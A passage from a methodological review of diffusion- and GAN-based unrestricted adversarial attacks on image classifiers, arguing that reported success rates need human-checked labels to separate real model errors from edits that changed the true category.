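### Attacks that mix two categories

Some attacks add features of the wrong category on purpose. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, start from the observation that classifiers often rely on context. A model that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand, for example. They therefore guide a diffusion model towards pictures that contain something of both categories. If the true category is "tiger" and the wrong one is "toilet paper", each denoising step uses

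prediction without a category + (1 − μ) · ω · (direction towards "tiger") + μ · ρ · (direction towards "toilet paper and tiger").

Here ω and ρ set the strength of the guidance, and μ, between 0 and 1, sets what share of it goes to the mixture. A separate term pushes the image towards what the attacked classifier classifies as toilet paper.

As μ rose from 0 to 0.5, the average success rate over nine classifiers rose from 52.1% to 69.5%, and two standard measures of image quality also improved. But at high values of μ, Collins and colleagues found two kinds of unwanted picture. "Dual class" pictures showed both the original category and the wrong one, so "toilet paper" was an acceptable answer. In "flipped class" pictures, the wrong category had replaced the original entirely, so "toilet paper" was the correct answer. Someone choosing μ only by success rate and image quality would have picked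 the setting with the most class drift.

Collins and colleagues chose μ = 0.2 instead, where the success rate was 56.8%. They found neither problem in the samples they inspected at that value, and the pictures were also statistically closest to a set of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. But the best value seemed to vary between pairs of categories, so a value that is safe for tigers may be too high for another category. Their published algorithm also allows μ to rise after a failed attempt, which would give the largest share of the wrong category to the pictures that fail most often.

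The success rate of these pictures on ViT-H, a large classifier not used to make them, rose from 32.6% at μ = 0 to 53.7% at μ = 0.5. Collins and colleagues attribute such transfer to misleading cues that many classifiers have learned independently. Class drift would also produce it, because any competent classifier will label a picture "toilet paper" if it shows toilet paper. High transfer is therefore weak evidence of a shared weakness until someone has checked the labels.

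Another version of the attack targets the wrong category whose name is closest in meaning to the true one. It succeeded 68.2% of the time on average, compared with 56.8% for randomly chosen categories. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce subtle errors, such as confusing similar breeds of dog. A blend of two similar breeds may have no clear true label, even for a breeder, whereas an image of a tiger with slight traces of toilet paper still clearly shows a tiger.

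### Similarity as evidence of an unchanged category

Other attacks rely more heavily on similarity. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from a photograph and warn that even slight changes to its latent code can cause "severe semantic drift". To prevent this, they first fine-tune the diffusion model on the photograph so that it returns much the same picture when the code changes, and then search for a code that fools a classifier. Reconstructing the photographs with the fine-tuned model, without an attack, raised the classifiers' average error rate from 6.8% to 7.6%, so reconstruction explains little of the attack's success.

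Jiang and colleagues compare each result with its original using LPIPS, another measure of visual structure, and the embeddings of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. Their strongest attack succeeded 88.0% of the time on classifiers it had not used, with a CLIP similarity of 0.83, and a milder version succeeded 62.1% of the time, with a similarity of 0.91. The stronger attack may be better at fooling classifiers, or it may change the true category of more images, and these scores cannot show which. They say that such measures do not fully capture visual consistency, and they also compare some pictures by eye.

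Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, generate a picture of a requested category and can copy in parts of a reference photograph. A map m, with values from 0 to 1, decides what to copy at each step:

new picture = m · reference photograph + (1 − m) · generated picture.

The map marks the regions the target model relies on most to support the true label. This is a doubtful way to protect the category, because the model may rely on the wrong regions. If it recognises sharks by the sea, the map will preserve the sea and allow the shark to change. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on ResNet-50. The main results assess the pictures with four measures of quality and similarity, none of which identifies what a picture shows.

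High similarity would be good evidence that an edit kept the category if edits that change the category always lowered similarity a lot. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) provides a useful comparison because its edits are meant to move a picture from one category to another. The paper tests three pairs of ImageNet categories and measures similarity with the embeddings of a general image model, where 1 means identical. The two figures in each cell come from two versions of the method.

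| Categories | Similarity to the original | Share that the classifier assigned to the other category |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 0.92 and 0.90 | 47% and 81% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 0.91 and 0.88 | 77% and 95% |
| Egyptian cat and Persian cat | 0.85 and 0.78 | 85% and 97% |

An edit designed to turn a cheetah into a cougar can therefore still have a similarity score of about 0.9. Without human labels, we don't know how many of the edits changed the category, and because the score is high either way, we can't infer from it that the category stayed the same. Removing a cheetah's spots may alter only a small part of the image but much of the evidence that the animal is a cheetah, whereas adding fog to a picture of a castle alters nearly every pixel without changing the category.

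### Edits that are meant to change the category

ACE, the method used by Jeanneret and colleagues, turns an ordinary attack into a counterfactual explanation. Like other counterfactual methods, it searches for a small change that produces the new label, but it passes each candidate picture through a filter before it reaches the classifier. The filter adds a little noise, then removes it with a diffusion model. This wipes out faint patterns that would change the classifier's output without being visible, so the search has to make changes that people can see. ACE then finds the regions that changed most and restores the original picture everywhere else. Without this step, an edit to a smile might also change the person's hairstyle.

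Researchers who build explanations want a high *flip rate*, which is the share of edited pictures that receive the new label. An attacker would call the same number the attack success rate. When the label changes from Egyptian cat to Persian cat, the new label is correct if the edit has turned the cat into a Persian. If the cat still looks Egyptian, the new label is wrong, and only then is the picture an adversarial example on Freiesleben's account.

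ACE can reveal such errors. Its edits to faces suggested that one classifier classified high cheekbones as a smile. Jeanneret and colleagues then photographed a person with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and the classifier labelled the photograph "smiling". Red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. No generator had edited the photograph, so the true label was not in doubt. Photographing a real example of a suspected error is a good way to check an edit, although it works better for a frown or make-up than for a zebra's stripes.

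For most object edits, researchers would have to ask people what the edited pictures show and report how many they discarded, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did for their synthetic faces. The main results for InSUR, ScoreAdv and Jiang and colleagues' attack include no similar count of pictures that changed category, so some of the reported successes may be cases where the classifier was right.

### A car beside a pedestrian

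In *semantic segmentation*, a model gives every pixel a label, such as "road", "car" or "person", so a single edit can change some true labels and leave others unchanged. Qiu and colleagues extended SemanticAdv to this task. In a street scene of 256 × 256 pixels, they chose a pedestrian as the target and had an editor insert a car nearby. As with faces, they mixed the editor's feature maps for the scene with and without the car, looking for a mixture that fooled the segmentation model. The model then missed the pedestrian, who was still visible.

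In the edited scene, the correct label for each pixel that now shows the car is "car", and every other pixel keeps its old label. Suppose the pedestrian takes up 800 pixels and the car 5,000, and the model labels every pixel correctly except the visible pedestrian pixels, which it labels "road".

| | Car beside the pedestrian | Car covers a quarter of the pedestrian | Car covers the whole pedestrian |
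|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels whose true label changed | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Pedestrian pixels still visible | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| Errors against the new labels | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| Mismatches with the old labels | 5,800 | 5,600 | 5,000 |

Comparing the output with the old labels would count the whole car as a mistake, although the model detected it correctly. In the last case, it would count 5,000 errors, although the model made none. A self-driving car might still need to allow for someone stepping out from behind the parked car, but segmentation labels only what is visible.

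The rule assumes that the editor changed nothing outside the car. This needs checking, because the feature maps cover the whole scene with a grid of 16 × 16 cells, each corresponding to a block of 16 × 16 pixels. A block at the edge of the car may include part of the pedestrian. If the mixture smeared the pedestrian into the pavement, "person" would no longer clearly be the right label for those pixels.

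In a second example, Qiu and colleagues inserted a car and the model labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian. As with the Labrador, this is an error only if the label list separates riders from pedestrians. If both count as "person", the change is harmless. The bicycle is the main evidence that someone is a rider, so human judges might have made the same mistake if the new car had hidden it. These two examples were selected, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

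### Image-text models as judges

An image-text model could label thousands of edited pictures in minutes. CLIP, for instance, can compare a picture's embedding with each label's embedding and choose the closest label. Larger models such as LLaVA and Qwen can answer a written question about the picture.

Such a judge is useful only if it does not make the same mistakes as the target model. Hu, Wang and colleagues argue against using CLIP to decide whether an attacked picture still fits its description, because the test would be reliable only where CLIP is. As evidence, they made pictures to fool one version of CLIP, gave several models the choice between "police car", "ambulance", "taxi" and "school bus", and measured the relative success rate.

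| Model that labelled the pictures | Relative success rate |
|---|---|
| The CLIP version under attack | 97.5% |
| Five other CLIP versions | 27.8% to 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.2% |

If the pictures still showed the requested vehicles, Qwen wrongly reported a changed category for about a third of them. The percentages all fit a set of about 40 pictures, so the test is small, and newer models may be harder to fool. As is common in such experiments, this one also doesn't rule out real category changes. A picture that had really turned from a taxi into a police car would raise every number in the table.

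The choice of vehicles makes that possibility more serious. Paint does not determine whether a vehicle is a car, but it is strong evidence that the vehicle is a taxi or police car. A generator can change the paint without altering the vehicle's shape. The four options did not include "both" or "cannot tell".

An image-text model used as a judge may make the same errors as the target model even when the attack does not transfer. Collins and colleagues show a photograph of a school bus beside snowbanks that a classifier labelled a snowplough. A model trained on captioned photographs probably had many snowploughs in snow in its training data too, and could make the same mistake. The judge may also share components with the editor. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which both Collins and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues used, encodes its prompts with a text encoder from CLIP. If CLIP is then used to judge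 whether the picture matches the prompt, its judgement is not independent of the editor.

Visual similarity measures avoid some of these problems. Hu, Wang and colleagues prefer them because they depend less on the high-level features that an attack can exploit. But a judge needs those features to tell a cheetah from a cougar, so the measures that are hardest to fool are also the least able to distinguish categories. The models that distinguish categories best are open to the same attacks as the target.

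An image-text model can still reduce the number of pictures people have to check. As with a second face recogniser, its agreement with the original label is more informative than its disagreement, so people could check every picture it rejects and only a random sample of those it accepts. They need the sample because the model may miss a change that matters, such as the coat colour that separates two varieties of Labrador.

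## Human labels and the corrected attack success rate

To measure how often an attack causes an actual model error, researchers have to show people the edited pictures and give them the same task as the model. For an object classifier, the task is to choose which of the listed things the picture shows, and for a face verifier, it is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. In many studies of adversarial images, people instead judge whether a picture looks real or retouched, and those judgments are poor evidence about the true label.

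### Realism and the true label

In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used StyleGAN to generate pictures of cars, cats and ten kinds of scene, adjusting the generator's settings until a classifier failed. Its style settings control visible properties such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, while its noise settings control only fine detail. Three paid workers chose a category for each of 4,800 pictures. The majority's choice matched the intended category for 98.7% of the style-based pictures and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. In a separate test, workers took only 70.8% of the style-based pictures for real photographs, which means many pictures looked generated but still clearly showed the intended category.

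An image can also look realistic without showing the intended label. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, trained a GAN to draw digits that a certified classifier would get wrong. Workers confirmed the intended label for 80% of the digits that appeared to fool the classifier. For a GAN without this extra training, they confirmed only 66% of the digits that appeared to fool it. But when workers had to find the one generated digit among ten, they missed it 50% of the time for the first GAN and 53% for the second, so a realism test would have ranked the second slightly higher.

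### What people saw in generated and altered images

Song and colleagues also generated faces to fool a gender classifier. Five workers labelled each face and could answer "N/A" if it fitted neither category. The majority judged 91.1% of the faces to have the intended gender, but all five workers agreed on only about 55% of them. Under the unanimity rule that Brown and colleagues proposed for their contest, the success rate could therefore be at most about 55%.

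Some of this disagreement may come from poor image quality, since the faces were apparently only 64 pixels wide. Song and colleagues tested their procedure on ordinary handwritten digits, where 99.6% of the majority votes were right, but they don't report a similar test on ordinary faces. Without one, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the attack.

*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) included such comparisons. Its attack, ScoreAG, uses a diffusion model to alter a photograph or generate a new picture. Sixty people labelled 200 small images from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, 50 of each kind in the table, and could answer "Other / I don't know". They saw the adversarial images first so that the unaltered ones could not influence how they labelled them.

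| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Photographs altered by the attack | 2% | 94% |
| Generated without the attack | 94% | 94% |
| Generated with the attack | 0% | 70% |

The 70% is low partly because Kollovieh and colleagues kept only the generated images that the classifier got wrong. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures and 60 show the wrong thing. A good classifier will disagree with the intended label on nearly all of those 60. If it also misclassifies 5% of the other 940, that adds 47 real errors. The wrong pictures are then 6% of everything generated but 56% of the apparent successes (60 of 107). An effective attack adds real errors and so lowers that share, which would explain why Dunn and colleagues' attack did better than their ordinary GAN. Judges should therefore check the apparent successes, because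 a random sample of all the editor's output can make the problem look much smaller than it is.

None of these four studies asked people to label the results of a requested attribute edit. Song and colleagues and Dunn and colleagues generated their pictures from scratch, and ScoreAG changes whatever helps to fool the classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues' style changes come closest to such an edit. They also attacked a gender classifier with generated and reconstructed faces, and noticed that some women's faces became more masculine and some men lost their beards, but they didn't have workers label the faces. We can infer little about faces from the 98.7% for scenes, cars and cats, because a man without his beard may look like a woman to some judges, whereas a bedroom with different furniture is still a bedroom. Liang and colleagues asked whether edited faces showed the same person, but those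 edits were not attacks.

### SCOOTER and the attacks that people noticed

SCOOTER has the most careful procedure of these studies, but Fazlija and colleagues asked participants only whether the images looked modified, not what the images showed.

They recruited participants through Prolific, an online service, for a study that took about 18 minutes and paid a base rate of £9 an hour. Because many of the attacks change colours, participants first had to pass a five-image test for colour blindness. They then had to identify the retouched picture in at least five of six pairs. In the main part, each person rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images served as attention checks, and anyone who failed two or more was excluded. In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited gave usable ratings.

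In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) described an earlier design that called for 690 participants per attack. Simulations based on the first three experiments later showed that 50 were enough. In total, 346 people gave 34,600 ratings.

The researchers attacked a classifier already trained to resist small pixel changes. They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labeled correctly, each showing exactly one ImageNet object. An attack passed as unnoticeable only if its images' average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for the untouched photographs. The researchers checked this with an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the difference is small, because an ordinary significance test can miss a real difference when there are too few participants.

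All six attacks failed.

| Attack | Main change | Attack success rate | Average rating, attacked images | Average rating, untouched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Recolours regions using realistic colour distributions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Changes edges and textures with a diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
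| AdvPP | Sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds with a diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Redraws the picture with a diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

SemAdv is a simple colour attack, unrelated to Qiu and colleagues' SemanticAdv. AdvPP came closest to passing, but its gap of 1.1 points was more than five times the limit. NCF fooled the classifier most often and people least often, yet it ranked first on a combined score from eight automatic measures of image quality.

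Fazlija and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the images. It recognised 89% to 95% of the images from four of the attacks as modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a human study of one attack.

The success rates in the table are uncorrected because nobody checked the labels. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, so some of its successes may be class drift. In another of their examples, NCF gives a strong red colouring to a photograph labelled "green lizard". Whether that label is still correct depends on whether the judges treat it as a species name or a description.

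Researchers could keep SCOOTER's recruitment and attention checks but change the question. Judges can't choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so the list could include the original label, the classifier's new label and several similar ones, with options for "more than one", "none of these" and "cannot tell".

### Calculating the corrected success rate

The *corrected success rate* is the share of edits after which the prediction is wrong and the true label has stayed the same:

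corrected success rate = edits with a wrong prediction and an unchanged true label / all edits.

Suppose a binary classifier labels 1,000 photographs correctly. After an attacker edits them, 800 predictions change. Human judges find that the true label also changed in 150 of those 800 cases, and in 20 of the 200 cases where the prediction stayed the same.

| | True label kept | True label changed | Total |
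|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Prediction kept | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

With only two possible labels, a prediction that changes along with the true label must be correct. The corrected success rate is therefore 650/1,000, or 65%, instead of the 80% the attacker would have reported. The classifier is also wrong about the 20 images whose true label changed but whose prediction didn't, so it errs on 670 of the edited images, or 67%. Researchers should report the two figures separately because the 65% measures the attack, while the other 2 percentage points are invariance-based errors, which the attacker wasn't trying to cause.

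With more than two categories, an edit can change both an image's true label and the classifier's prediction, and the two can still disagree. Such an image adds to the classifier's error rate but not to the corrected success rate.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. In the example, 81% of the apparent successes are real (650 of 800). The 88.8% that Song and colleagues report for certified classifiers and the 80% that Dunn and colleagues report are also shares of apparent successes, because workers saw only images that the classifier had already misclassified. These figures leave out failed attempts, so they are not comparable with a success rate over all edits.

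The correction can be small or very large. It lowers the success rate from 98% to at most 94% in ScoreAG's test on altered photographs. Dunn and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a digit classifier. The attack's success rate fell from 8.34% to 0.83% when its developers counted only digits that people could probably read.

If the judges cannot settle on a label for some images, a range is more accurate than a single figure. For example, if 40 of the 650 images above had no settled label, the corrected rate would be between 61% (counting none of them as successful attacks) and 65% (counting all of them).

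### What a sample of checked images can prove

Researchers don't need to have every image checked, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a share p of the images changed label, the chance of finding no changes in 100 random checks is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

If p = 3%, a sample of 100 has about a 4.8% chance of being clean. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample of 100 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30 images in every 1,000. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean checks.

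Estimates are just as uncertain when the sample does contain changed labels. Suppose the judges check 100 of the 800 apparent successes above and find that the edit changed the true label in 19 of them. The best estimate of the corrected rate is 80% × 0.81, or about 65%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 71%.

Adding more judges per image makes each label more reliable but doesn't make the sample of images larger. The 60 participants in the ScoreAG study gave 3,000 answers about only 50 altered photographs. By majority judgment, three of the photographs no longer matched their original label, which is compatible with a true rate of label change between about 1% and 17%.

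A sample can also be too small to estimate reliably how often each edit changes the label. If researchers spread 100 checks over 17 attributes, each attribute gets about six. Finding no label changes in six checks is compatible with a true rate of 39%, so a low average could hide one attribute that often changes the label. The sample also has to be random, since images chosen for a paper's figures may be unusually good.

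### Majority votes and judges who don't know the person

A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. Suppose 60% of people would label an edited face female and 40% male. A panel of five will label it female by majority about 68% of the time, but if all five have to agree, they will label it female only 8% of the time. If researchers publish the votes for each image, readers can apply a stricter rule.

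Judges' labels for the unedited photographs help show where the disagreement comes from. If judges also disagree about the gender of many of these faces, the edit is not the only cause, and researchers can limit the test to photographs on which the judges agreed.

To label identity, the judges should compare the edited face with a different photograph of the person. They should also judge ordinary same-person and different-person pairs as a baseline.

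Suppose strangers accept 80% of the ordinary same-person pairs, 10% of the different-person pairs and 66% of the edited pairs. If a share k of the edits kept the person's identity, then

0.66 = 0.80k + 0.10(1 − k),

which gives k = 0.8. The judges rejected 34% of the edited pairs, but the estimate is that only 20% of the edits changed the person. This assumes that the edited faces are as easy to judge as the ordinary ones. A face that has drifted only partway towards a stranger's will probably fool more judges than a real stranger would, in which case 80% is too high. AlignFace's participants judged only similarity, so their answers could not provide such an estimate.

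Friends and relatives would be better judges than strangers for some purposes. In *StyleAdv*, Le and Carlsson edit faces in photographs posted online so that automated recognisers fail to identify them. They want the edited faces to resemble the originals and aren't trying to stop people from recognising anyone. People who see these pictures will often know the person shown, so testing with strangers would not be enough. To test the face alone, researchers should crop the pictures so that friends can't rely on clothes or the setting.

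### What wrong labels do to adversarial training

Developers often train a model on successful attacks, giving each edited image the label of its original. In the example with 1,000 edits, 150 of the 800 apparent successes, or about 19%, would then have the wrong label. These errors would be systematic. If adding a moustache made some women look like men to most judges, developers would repeatedly train a classifier of apparent gender to label such faces female.

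Rauter and colleagues found that the program from Tramèr and colleagues' study often mislabeled the digits it had altered. After further training on 500 of these images with the program's labels, a standard model did worse than random guessing on ordinary digits. Rauter and colleagues ran the same comparison on a model they had already trained to resist small pixel changes.

| Labels in the further training | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on perturbed digits | Accuracy on handmade digits with a new true label |
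|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| The program's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |

The human labels gave better results on all three tests, but the model still lost much of its resistance to perturbations. A standard model trained on both kinds of image at once did better, scoring 79.0% on the perturbed digits and 71.0% on the handmade ones. The further training appears to have used only the 500 altered images, so a few wrong labels mixed into a large, correctly labelled set would probably do less damage.

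Poursaeed and colleagues' results fit that expectation. After they trained their gender classifier on the adversarial faces, whose labels no one had checked, its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly, from 95.7% to 96.2%. Its accuracy on adversarial faces rose from 0% to 83.6%, but this is harder to interpret because the test faces had unchecked labels too, so learning the wrong label for some faces would have raised the classifier's score.

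Unchecked labels can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on 80,000 digits from their GAN, then trained the GAN to attack it again. After 30 rounds, more than 80% of the GAN's digits still appeared to fool the classifier. They conclude that adversarial training doesn't stop their attack. But workers had not labelled the digits from these rounds, so the GAN may have succeeded partly by drawing the wrong digit.

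### Three controls for an attribute attack

Even a corrected success rate doesn't show what caused the errors. To find out, researchers can give the classifier and the judges three other versions of each photograph: a *reconstruction* with no requested change, an *unoptimised edit* that makes the requested change without trying to fool the classifier, and a *random edit* with settings drawn from the range the attacker could search.

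The numbers below are invented, apart from the last row, which repeats the earlier example. Each row covers 1,000 images.

| Version | Prediction changed | Prediction and true label both changed | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 40 | 10 | 3% |
| Unoptimised edit | 180 | 110 | 7% |
| Random edit | 220 | 130 | 9% |
| Optimised attack | 800 | 150 | 65% |

The reconstructions show that damage from the editor explains few of the errors. Among images whose prediction changed, the unoptimised edits change the true label almost as often as the attack does, so most of the label changes probably come from the requested attribute or whatever the editor changes along with it. The search for a successful attack causes most of the real errors, since it raises the corrected success rate from 7% to 65%.

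If random edits instead had a corrected success rate of 60%, the classifier would be unreliable on edited images in general, and the attacker would hardly need to search. If the optimised attack changed the true label much more often than the unoptimised edit, the search itself would probably be changing the image's category or turning faces into other people.

The random edits need to match the attacker's in strength and number of attempts. If an attacker tries ten optimised edits and reports the best one, that edit should be compared with the most damaging of ten random edits, as Joshi and colleagues did. An attacker's single attempt should be compared with a single random edit.
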